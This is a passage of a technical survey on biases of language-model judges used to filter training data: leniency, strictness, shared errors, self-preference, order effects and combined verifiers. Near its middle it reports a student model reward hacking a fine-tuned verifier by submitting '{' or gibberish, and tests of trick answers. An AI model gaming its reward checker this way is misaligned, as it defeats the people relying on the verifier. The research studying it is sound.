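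Two judges can also agree often because both give the same verdict most of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed on more than 96% of the video claims, but each accepted about 95% of them, so they would have agreed on about 91% by chance. An agreement of 96% would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.55. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judge models agreed with each other on 79.1% of verdicts when they had the correct answers and on 92.6% when they did not. The researchers attribute the increase to the prompt, which narrowed the range of verdicts the judges gave, rather than to real consensus.

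The TREC recheck suggests that models can share labelling tendencies that people don't. On the disputed sentences labelled from scratch, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o with a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the second person. Both models labelled about half the disputed sentences as partial support. If GPT-4o had been checked only against Llama's labels, it would have looked considerably more accurate than it did against the second person's. A developer who checks one model with another therefore still needs people to label some of the claims on which the models agree, since any shared mistakes will be among them.

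## Systematic biases of model judges

Judge models tend to repeat their mistakes. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked three commercial models five times each whether pieces of hardware code were correct. The five verdicts were identical for 93% to 94% of the items, and taking the majority didn't improve accuracy. A majority vote partly cancels out random mistakes but doesn't remove a bias, meaning a tendency to make the same kind of mistake, and a student model can learn that bias from the data.

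### Leniency

A lenient judge accepts too many bad items. One likely reason is that an omission or an invented detail gives the judge nothing to object to. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as a success. This mistake made up at least 48% of each judge's errors.

Claims with invented details cause the same difficulty. *JuryProbe* (2026) took 300 claims and added statements that the reference text didn't mention. A panel of judges that had the reference accepted 42 of the altered claims and all 300 clean ones. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gave seven models whole court opinions and claims about them. The best models were right about 97% of the time, but all were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction. Invented citations to plausible cases caused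 the largest drop in accuracy.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed et al., 2025) measured leniency on a larger scale. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Even the best judge at catching invalid feedback missed more than 25% of it.

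Models that wrote good feedback were not necessarily good at judging it. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid items (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%). The judges were lenient even though they had to write an analysis before each verdict. The prompt may have encouraged leniency by presenting the feedback as a teaching assistant's work. These models are also well behind the current best.

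The lenient teacher in the section on human labels raised purity only from 80% to 83.7%, and most of the 14 judges would do about as well.

Jain and colleagues tried two remedies when estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid. A majority vote of the 14 judges was wrong by up to 4.8 percentage points, even after the team had repaired many verdicts that the program couldn't read. A minority veto, which marks an item as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges do, was wrong by at most 2.8 points. The team needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

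The veto is less useful as a filter than that small error suggests. It accepted 69.1% of the invalid items and rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. If 92.8% of the feedback is valid, these mistakes nearly cancel, because the veto wrongly rejects 4.2% of all items and wrongly accepts 5.0%. The estimated valid share is then 93.6%. In the batch of 10,000 claims, of which only 80% are supported, a veto with the same error rates would accept 7,640 supported claims and 1,382 unsupported ones. The estimated supported share would be 90.2%, about ten points too high, and only 84.7% of the accepted claims would be supported.

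The other remedy is a regression that corrects the estimate for each judge's error rates. It uses this relation, where *v* is the share of items that are valid:

share accepted = *v* × (share of valid items accepted) + (1 − *v*) × (share of invalid items accepted)

The first teacher in the running example accepts 84% of all claims, 95% of the supported ones and 40% of the unsupported ones. Solving for *v*, the share of claims that are supported, gives (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 80%, the true figure. The full regression fits all 14 writers and 14 judges at once, using human labels for some of the writers to keep the error rates realistic. Without any labels, its estimates were wrong by up to 15.8 points. With labels for one writer, it matched the best voting rule. With labels for five, its largest error on the remaining writers averaged 1.2 points.

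The regression corrects only the total, so a developer still doesn't know which accepted items are bad. It also assumes that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model wrote the text, but *Variation in Verification* showed that in mathematics, judges can miss far more of a strong model's mistakes than a weak one's.

### Judges that are too strict

Other judges err in the opposite direction and reject correct work. In his main experiment, Mahmud used 114 hardware designs, each with a correct and a faulty version, and confirmed the labels by simulation. Twelve models judged one version at a time against a written specification. Eleven of them accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty versions, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. They misapplied rules of the programming language or invented requirements that weren't in the specification.

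Judges of factual claims can invent requirements too. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B often marked a claim as false because it rounded a number, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow minor rounding. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), researchers reviewed 25 statements about Canadian case law that a judge had marked as unsupported and considered about 40% of the penalties excessive, typically because the judge had objected to introductory or concluding remarks.

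Wrong reference labels can make a judge look stricter than it is. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on checking short programs against written requirements. When the prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 60.7% of the correct programs on average. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models, which rejected 20.3% under the original scoring. Farrag found that the code supplied with one benchmark never ran its tests, and that 79 programs had defects despite passing an audit of the labels. With corrected labels, the rate was 5.9%, or 3.7% when the prompt asked only for a verdict.

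The table shows how widely the two error rates vary. It includes an extreme case from *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge code that reproduces charts, and a mathematics judge from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Judge | What it judged | Good items rejected | Bad items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-R1, in *ChartJudgeBench* | Reproduced charts | 1.9% | 90.6% |
| Most of Jain and colleagues' 14 models | Feedback on programs | under 4% | over 75% |
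| Llama 3.3 70B, tested by Mahmud | Hardware code | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, tested by Mahmud | Hardware code | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1, tested by Mahmud | Hardware code | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cited by Gupta and Joshi | Mathematics answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Farrag's six models, verdict only | Short programs | 3.7% | 1.0% |

A judge can also be more generous on one criterion than on another. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. The judge's average was 0.202 above the human average for correctness, but only 0.035 above it for staying within the retrieved text. Even on that second criterion, agreement on individual answers was limited, with a kappa of only 0.40. A developer therefore has to measure both error rates on the project's own claims, using the project's own prompt.

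Asking a judge for its reason before its verdict can make it less strict. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first, and in 15 responses the reason contradicted the verdict. Gemma 4, for instance, called a module correct and then explained that it was buggy. Mahmud tested two changes separately on three models that tended to answer briefly. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, but telling the models to trace the logic while still giving the verdict first lowered it by 1 point. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly because the models rejected fewer correct modules.

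This probably explains why asking for explanations often made judges stricter in Jin and Chen's study, where the prompt asked for the explanation after the verdict. Models that already reasoned at length gained little from Mahmud's changes. For judges of claims, a developer can also state in the prompt what doesn't count as an error, such as rounding to the nearest whole number.

### Errors shared with the student

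A teacher is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

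The team then graded the other models using one model's answers as the key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

As a simplified example, suppose that one model answers 80% of the questions correctly, another answers 60% correctly, and the weaker model is never right where the stronger one is wrong. Both are then wrong on 20% of the questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they agree on a wrong answer for 12% of all the questions and on the right answer for 60%, a total of 72%. A judge that marks answers correct when they match its own would therefore give the other model a score of 72%, which is 12 points too high for the weaker model and 8 points too low for the stronger one.

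A judge can underrate a strong model overall and still miss most of that model's mistakes. The judge rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong itself, and these rejections can outnumber the few wrong answers it accepts.

Kim and colleagues' judges had no source to consult. A teacher that has the document can check a date even if it would have recalled the wrong one, so shared errors should matter less for claims it can look up. Shared errors are more likely to go undetected where the source is ambiguous or the claim depends on an inference.

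A developer can test for shared errors by having the teacher do the student's task on a few dozen sources and asking people to label the unsupported claims in both models' outputs. If the teacher makes the same unsupported claims as the student, it will probably accept them when it judges the student's work.

Using a teacher from another company helps only somewhat. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models shared more errors, even after controlling for company and size. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. They recommend using human labels to measure the error for each pairing of judge and judged model.

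### Favour towards related models

Developers often use the same model to write a student's training examples and later judge the student's output. The student picks up that model's style, and the judge may favour text that resembles its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small student model trained on each set of answers. The large models then compared the students' answers to test questions.

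The leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate, while Gemini gives the same student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the 50% average. The leakage score is the mean of this excess and the equivalent excess for Gemini and its student. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B as the student.

| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
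|---|---|
| It is the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer learned from the judge's answers, and reused the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer learned from the judge's answers, and used new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Not every pair of judges showed this effect. Comparing GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 gave scores of −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen 2.5 14B students. This doesn't prove that either judge was fair, because the score would be zero if both preferred the same student for its style.

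The smallest students had the highest scores, which is a concern for developers who train small models. The bias was weakest on mathematics and other questions with a definite answer, and stronger on writing and programming. Checking a claim against a source has a fairly definite answer, so the bias may be smaller there than in the table, but the experiment didn't include that task.

Rewriting the answers is a better test for this bias than asking the judge whether it recognises its student's work. Judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, although a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model removed stylistic features from the answers while keeping the meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%, and changing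 the wording to 11.2%.

Rewriting the answers was a less successful remedy. In a separate test with human labels, Li and colleagues measured the gap between GPT-4's mistakes in favour of related students and those in favour of other models. The gap was 17.8 points at first, 18.7 with paraphrased answers, 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning, and 7.3 after adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples. It is simpler to have one model family write the training data and another judge the student.

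### When the judge's own knowledge replaces the source

A judge may rely on facts it learned in training instead of the source. It can then reject a claim that the source supports, or accept one that is true but missing from the source. Tamber and colleagues' best judge often made the second mistake.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 model judges whether an answer to a question agreed with a supplied reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one. For a question about a goalkeeper, they changed it from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge that follows the reference should then accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon".

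The table gives accuracy on science questions, which produced the largest drops of the four datasets.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so the problem is much smaller in some models. Size alone didn't help, and some larger Qwen models did worse than smaller ones.

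The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the new reference. Lee and colleagues traced this to what the models had learned. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own wrong answer. The drop was larger when the new reference named someone famous or when the question concerned a fact that never changes.

Judges can also reject true new information because it conflicts with what they have learned. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) used two small judges, phi4 and Llama 3.2, to check updates to facts. The prompt included a source and stated that it was correct, but both judges rejected most of the conflicting updates. Filtering training data this way would remove the examples that could teach a student model something new.

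Prompting only partly fixes the problem. On the science questions, a firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, while worked examples made no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 66.2 points. With more plausible replacements, reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 points to 17.8, so it seems to make things worse mainly when the reference looks absurd. Developers whose sources contain fiction, recent changes or unusual local rules should test several models before choosing one.

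A judge's reliability also depends on what it is given besides the answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. However, adding a correct reference summary to a news article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, apparently because the judge flagged good sentences that differed from the summary. A plausible but wrong document raised false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

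Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, which reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. The developer should therefore give the judge the material the student wrote from and no other texts on the same subject.

### Order and length

When a model judge compares two answers, it may favour the one shown first or the longer one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reversed the order of the answers in 419 pairs. The smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, changed its verdict on 32% of them, while four releases of the much stronger MiniMax M2 changed theirs on 12% to 15%. With harmless padding added to an answer, the measured length bias was 55% for Qwen3 1.7B and about 13% for MiniMax.

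These biases matter most to developers who build training pairs of a better and a worse answer. They can run each comparison in both orders and discard the pair if the verdict changes. A judge that checks one claim at a time doesn't compare answers, but padding may still affect its verdicts. Developers can test for this by adding an empty phrase such as "It is worth noting that" to some claims and seeing whether the verdicts change.

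### What happens when the judge changes

Upgrading the teacher during a project also changes how the developer measures the data. In the running example, switching from the first teacher to the strict one would cut the share of accepted claims from 84% to 65%, so the student would seem to have become much worse even though it had not changed.

A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on three datasets of paired answers. Only two of the 18 upgrades made a difference too large to attribute to chance, both from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the 32B model, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on one dataset but stayed at about 77% on another. A different model came first on each dataset.

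The program that runs the judges and records their verdicts can also change the results. When the team had two judges debate, accuracy rose by up to 32 points, but the program recorded the first answer as the winner whenever it failed to parse a judge's opening verdict. The team hadn't stored the raw responses, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

A developer should therefore keep the raw responses, record the exact model and prompt, and count unreadable verdicts separately. Before changing the teacher, it is worth running the old and new models on the same labelled claims. If their error rates differ, acceptance rates from before and after the change aren't comparable.

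### A test kit

A developer can test for most of these biases by making small changes to claims and sources. The examples in the table use the factory sale from the section on rule checks and a deliberately false source about a famous building.

| Test | Source | Claim | Correct verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted contradiction | Harlow Textiles sold its Leeds factory for £12 million | Harlow Textiles sold its Leeds factory for £15 million | Reject | Leniency |
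| Planted addition | Harlow Textiles sold its Leeds factory for £12 million | Harlow Textiles sold its Leeds factory for £12 million after a year of talks | Reject | Leniency |
| Paraphrase | Harlow Textiles sold its Leeds factory to Brandt Mills | Brandt Mills bought the Leeds factory of Harlow Textiles | Accept | Strictness about wording |
| Altered source, matching claim | The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon | The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon | Accept | The judge's own knowledge |
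| Altered source, original claim | The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | Reject | The judge's own knowledge |

**Planted errors.** Demir and Canbaz's methods for creating false legal claims would also work for other documents. To create a contradiction, they had a model replace a name with another from the same court opinion, reverse the outcome, change a condition or attribute the majority's view to a dissenting judge. To create an unsupported claim, the model cited a case that the opinion never mentioned, referred to an argument that nobody had raised or added a plausible detail. The model read the whole opinion first so that the false claims would match the opinion's subject and vocabulary.

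Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. On the same 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's 12 judges missed 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%) and 28 of 504 real ones (5.6%). The false accept rate on planted errors therefore likely understates the rate on real errors, so the developer should also test the judge on unsupported claims that the student wrote. With 200 unsupported claims, a measured rate of 40% means the true rate could plausibly be from 33% to 47%.

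The kit also needs supported claims that resemble the faulty ones, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes such a set for answers that cite a document after a newer one has replaced it. Each faulty answer comes with three correct ones. One cites the newer document, one cites the old document for a date when it still applied, and one cites an older document that a later one updated but didn't replace. A judge that flags every old document will wrongly reject the last two.

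The judge's reasons need checking as well, because a judge can flag faulty data without correctly explaining the fault. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of Mahmud's faulty modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. Apparent false alarms also need checking. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 answers that judges had flagged even though the answers avoided the planted error. None was a genuine false alarm, and 22 contained a different real error.

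When sources are altered to test a judge, people should check that each change makes the claim supported or unsupported as intended. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), GPT-4o helped to rewrite evidence, for example by moving American air strikes from Yemen to Oman. Human reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that 88% fitted their intended labels. In an unchecked set with the same error rate, a perfect judge would appear to be wrong 12% of the time.

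To test whether a teacher favours its own model family's style, a model from that family and one from another family can each paraphrase the same supported and unsupported claims. If the teacher accepts more of the unsupported claims when its own family paraphrased them, it probably favours that style. A rule-based check can confirm that the names and numbers are unchanged, but a person should still read a sample to see whether the paraphrases dropped conditions or reversed who did what.

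The developer can run a second judge from a different model family on a few hundred of the student's claims, then have people label every claim on which the two judges disagree and a sample of those both accept.

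## Combining rules, several judges and people

Most developers have more than one way to check a claim, such as a few rules, one or two teacher models and some hours of a person's time. An extra verifier is worth having if it catches mistakes the others miss. But verifiers often make the same mistakes, and in that case adding a second one helps little.

### Two ways to combine checks

The stricter arrangement accepts a claim only if every check passes it. This reduces false accepts, but a single wrong rejection discards a supported claim. The more lenient arrangement runs a second check on claims the first one rejected and accepts a claim if either check passes it. This recovers supported claims, but the second check may also accept unsupported claims that the first had correctly rejected.

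If two verifiers err independently, with false accept rates *a*₁ and *a*₂ and false reject rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, the combined rates are:

| Arrangement | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | *a*₁ × *a*₂ | 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) |
| Second look at rejections | 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) | *r*₁ × *r*₂ |

Here are the results for the 10,000 claims, using the first teacher and the strict teacher from the section on human labels:

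| Arrangement | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher alone | 7,600 | 800 | 90.5% |
| Strict teacher alone | 6,400 | 100 | 98.5% |
| Both must accept | 6,080 | 40 | 99.3% |
| Strict teacher reviews the first teacher's rejections | 7,920 | 860 | 90.2% |

Developers who filter training data usually want each example to pass every check, because accepting bad examples does more harm than rejecting good ones. Rechecking rejected examples makes sense when the first check accepts almost nothing bad but rejects a lot of good work, as many answer checkers in mathematics do. With several judges, developers can also choose a rule between these two in strictness, such as the minority veto described under "Systematic biases of model judges".

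### When a rule and a teacher catch the same claims

Suppose a rule rejects 30% of the unsupported claims and 2% of the supported ones before the teacher sees them. That leaves 1,400 unsupported claims and 7,840 supported ones. The teacher accepts 95% of the remaining supported claims, or 7,448. The number of unsupported claims it accepts depends on which 600 the rule rejected.

| Unsupported claims that the rule catches | Unsupported claims accepted | Purity |
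|---|---|---|
| Only ones the teacher would have rejected | 800 | 90.3% |
| A random 30%, independent of the teacher | 560 | 93.0% |
| Only ones the teacher would have accepted | 200 | 97.4% |

The rule has the same error rates in every row. In the top row, adding it makes the data slightly worse than using the teacher alone, because of the claims the teacher would have kept, it removes 152 supported ones and no unsupported ones. It still saves 760 calls to the teacher, which may be reason enough to run it.

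A rule's overall catch rate is therefore a poor measure of what it adds to a teacher. The developer can measure this by running the rule on the reference-set claims that the teacher accepted. Adding the rule raises purity only if it rejects a larger share of the unsupported claims in that group than of the supported ones.

### Rules first, with a model for the rejections

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the second-look arrangement on mathematics answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 answers from four datasets and had GPT-4o mark each one against the answer key. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o's marks agreed closely with those of two people (kappa 0.93).

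The three rule checkers in this study accepted almost no wrong answers but missed some right ones. On answers from a strong reasoning model, the simplest checker, which mainly compares text, recognised only 86% of the right answers on average. All three did worst on the hardest dataset, where the simplest checker recognised 78%. On general science questions, all three recognised less than 60%. The checkers also missed more right answers from stronger models, which tend to solve the problems whose answers are hard to match.

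In the hybrid, a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) checks only the answers that the rule checker rejects. The team compared verifiers on a fixed set of answers, then used some of the verifiers to provide the reward when training a 7-billion-parameter student. The last column gives the student's average score on six mathematics tests, which was 41.0 before training.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Purity | Student's score |
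|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 92.9% | 99.5% | 55.0 |
| Small model alone | 76.1% | 97.5% | not trained |
| Rule checker, then small model | 95.7% | 98.0% | 57.3 |
| Rule checker, then fine-tuned small model | 96.8% | 98.1% | 55.6 |

The student scored 2.3 points higher with the hybrid than with the rule checker, but training took 25.7% longer. The student trained with the rule checker didn't catch up when it was trained for longer. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so chance may account for part of the gap. The hybrid also beat the small model alone, because the small model overcomplicated easy cases and the hybrid settled those by rule first. With the hybrid, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from about 0.5% to 2%.

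For the last row, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 examples of correct verification, and it improved on the fixed answers. But after about 450 steps of training the student, the verifier's rewards rose well above those GPT-4o would have given the same answers. The student had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or a long string of gibberish, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted. On another mathematics dataset, the student scored 55.5, against 58.7 with the rule checker alone.

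Letting a model overrule the rule checker leaves training open to this kind of reward hacking, because the student has to fool only one verifier. The rule checker rejected "{" every time, but the model could still accept it. If both had to accept an answer, "{" would have earned no reward, but the student would also have lost the reward for right answers that the rule doesn't recognise. A format check that every answer must pass first would be a cheaper defence against the crudest tricks.

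The team then tried 13 kinds of trick answer on a range of verifiers. The small model that had worked well in training still accepted stray symbols 23.6% of the time. The student had apparently been too weak to discover this, so a successful training run doesn't prove that a verifier is safe with a stronger student. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of each main kind of trick answer. When the team trained a student with it, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout. Reasoning before the verdict can make a judge more accurate, as Mahmud found, but it also creates more text that a misleading answer can influence.

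The order of the checks works only because the rule is so reliable when it accepts an example. Naboulsi's citation pipeline had the same structure, but its first check, a database lookup, approved some fabricated citations, so these never reached the judge.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

A developer without a good rule can have several models vote. If nine judges were each right 68% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right far more often than any one judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how far real judges fall short of that.

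The test used a task similar to checking claims. Nine models from seven companies read a short text and a statement, then decided whether the text implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if two judges are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The number of effective votes from *k* judges with mean correlation *φ* is:

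effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

The formula for effective votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), comes from survey sampling. Averaging *k* independent judges divides the variance of their errors by *k*, but a mean correlation of *φ* between their errors multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. The nine judges had a mean correlation of 0.391, so they provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges with this correlation would provide 1.95, and no number of them could provide more than about 2.6.

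The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it might seem. All nine judges chose the same label for 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. If the judges' errors had been independent, almost none of those labels would have been wrong. A developer who kept only the unanimous items would have discarded more than two-thirds of the data and still had 29 wrong labels.

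Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, and most of the items that all nine judges got wrong were among them. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't make them independent. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93, and asking for step-by-step reasoning also reduced it, to 1.94. Giving better judges more weight barely improved on a simple majority vote.

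It helps more to measure how strongly the judges' errors correlate and choose a pair with a low correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.161, so they provided 1.72 effective votes, slightly more than an average group of three judges. The project has to measure these correlations on its own labelled claims. They may be higher for current models, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors.

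In 2024, Verga and colleagues found that a panel of smaller models from different companies outperformed a single large judge. Kohli attributes the different conclusion to the choice of baseline, because the earlier work compared panels with the average judge and Kohli compared them with the best one. In Kohli's data, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, and the panel scored 4.5 points above that average but only 0.2 points above the best judge.

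A developer without human labels can't tell which judge is best, and the best judge differed across Kohli's datasets, so a panel protects against picking a poor one. With a few hundred labels, the developer can identify a good judge and avoid paying for the others.

### Self-review and review by another model

A developer can also ask a model to check its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models on nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. It measured the gain from a verifier as purity minus the base rate, which is 10.5 points for the first teacher in the running example. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. The gain shrank as the two models' answers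 became more alike.

Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from self-review because they already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, while older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models did so in 1% to 2%.

Models also seem more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written each one. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that all judges tend to miss, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of the others' mistakes would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

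Hiding the original answer didn't make the review independent, as models that solved the question again repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. If the new answer differed from the old one, the system identified a visible detail that would settle the matter, and a separate model call checked the image for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. At those rates, rechecking the first teacher's 8,400 accepted claims would raise purity only from 90.5% to 91.6% and discard about 920 supported claims. The method is more useful when many of the accepted items are wrong.

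By contrast, *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that self-review improved labels more than review by another model. Three models sorted 1,881 remarks by online tutors into eleven categories, such as giving a hint or correcting an error. Their average kappa with the reference labels rose from 0.32 to 0.64 when each model reviewed its own labels against the definitions, but only to 0.44 when another model did. The results of review by another model depended on the pair of models, and Claude often made GPT's labels worse by overcorrecting them.

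Gemini, one of the three models, had helped to produce the reference labels. A researcher and Gemini each labelled every remark, and another person settled only the 27% on which they disagreed. This may have favoured Gemini, which had the highest kappa after self-review (0.77), but GPT also reached 0.73. The task is probably a better explanation, because a model that applies eleven definitions in one pass can make careless mistakes and then fix them by rereading the definitions. Rereading can't fix a mistake the model makes every time, which is the kind Jin and colleagues found.

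A second model may also help simply because it is stronger. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each reviewer saw only the finished work.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Both by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude Opus 4.6, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

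The mixed pair clearly beat two reviews by Claude. But it led two reviews by GPT-5.4 by only about 4 points on the 29 pieces where they could be compared, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's ability may therefore matter more than its difference from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Song's main comparison uses one of the luckier combinations of runs. In other combinations, mixed pairs found as little as 44.7% of the planted errors. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Roughly 70% of the comments matched no planted error, although some of them may have identified real faults. A developer who rejected everything either reviewer criticised would therefore lose good data too.

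### Setting disagreements aside

When two judges disagree, the developer can discard the claim, keep it out of training until someone has looked at it, or ask a person to settle it. If the first teacher and the strict teacher judge all 10,000 claims independently, they divide them like this:

| Verdicts | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 6,080 | 40 |
| They disagree | 1,840 | 820 |
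| Both reject | 80 | 1,140 |

Discarding the 2,660 disputed claims leaves data with a purity of 99.3%. Human review of these claims would mainly recover usable data. If reviewers read all of them and made no mistakes, the developer would gain 1,840 supported claims, but purity would rise only to 99.5%. If the student model can write more claims at low cost, it may be better to discard the disputed ones and use the reviewers' time elsewhere.

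However, discarding examples can remove the ones a student most needs. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to spot malicious instructions hidden in retrieved documents. One model wrote and labelled 5,233 examples, and a larger model from another family labelled them again without seeing the original labels. The two models agreed on 95.0% of the examples, and Rai set the other 260 aside.

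The dataset included 120 deliberately difficult pairs, in which the same sentence was harmless in one document, such as a manual, and malicious in another. About half of these pairs lost at least one example because the models disagreed about it, so the models disagreed about at least a quarter of the examples in the pairs, compared with 4% of the training examples. Rai considers the labels in the pairs reliable because of how the pairs were built, which suggests that the second model was often wrong. Rai had reserved the pairs for testing and could restore them, but a developer who discarded such disputed examples from training data would lose many of the hardest correctly labelled ones.

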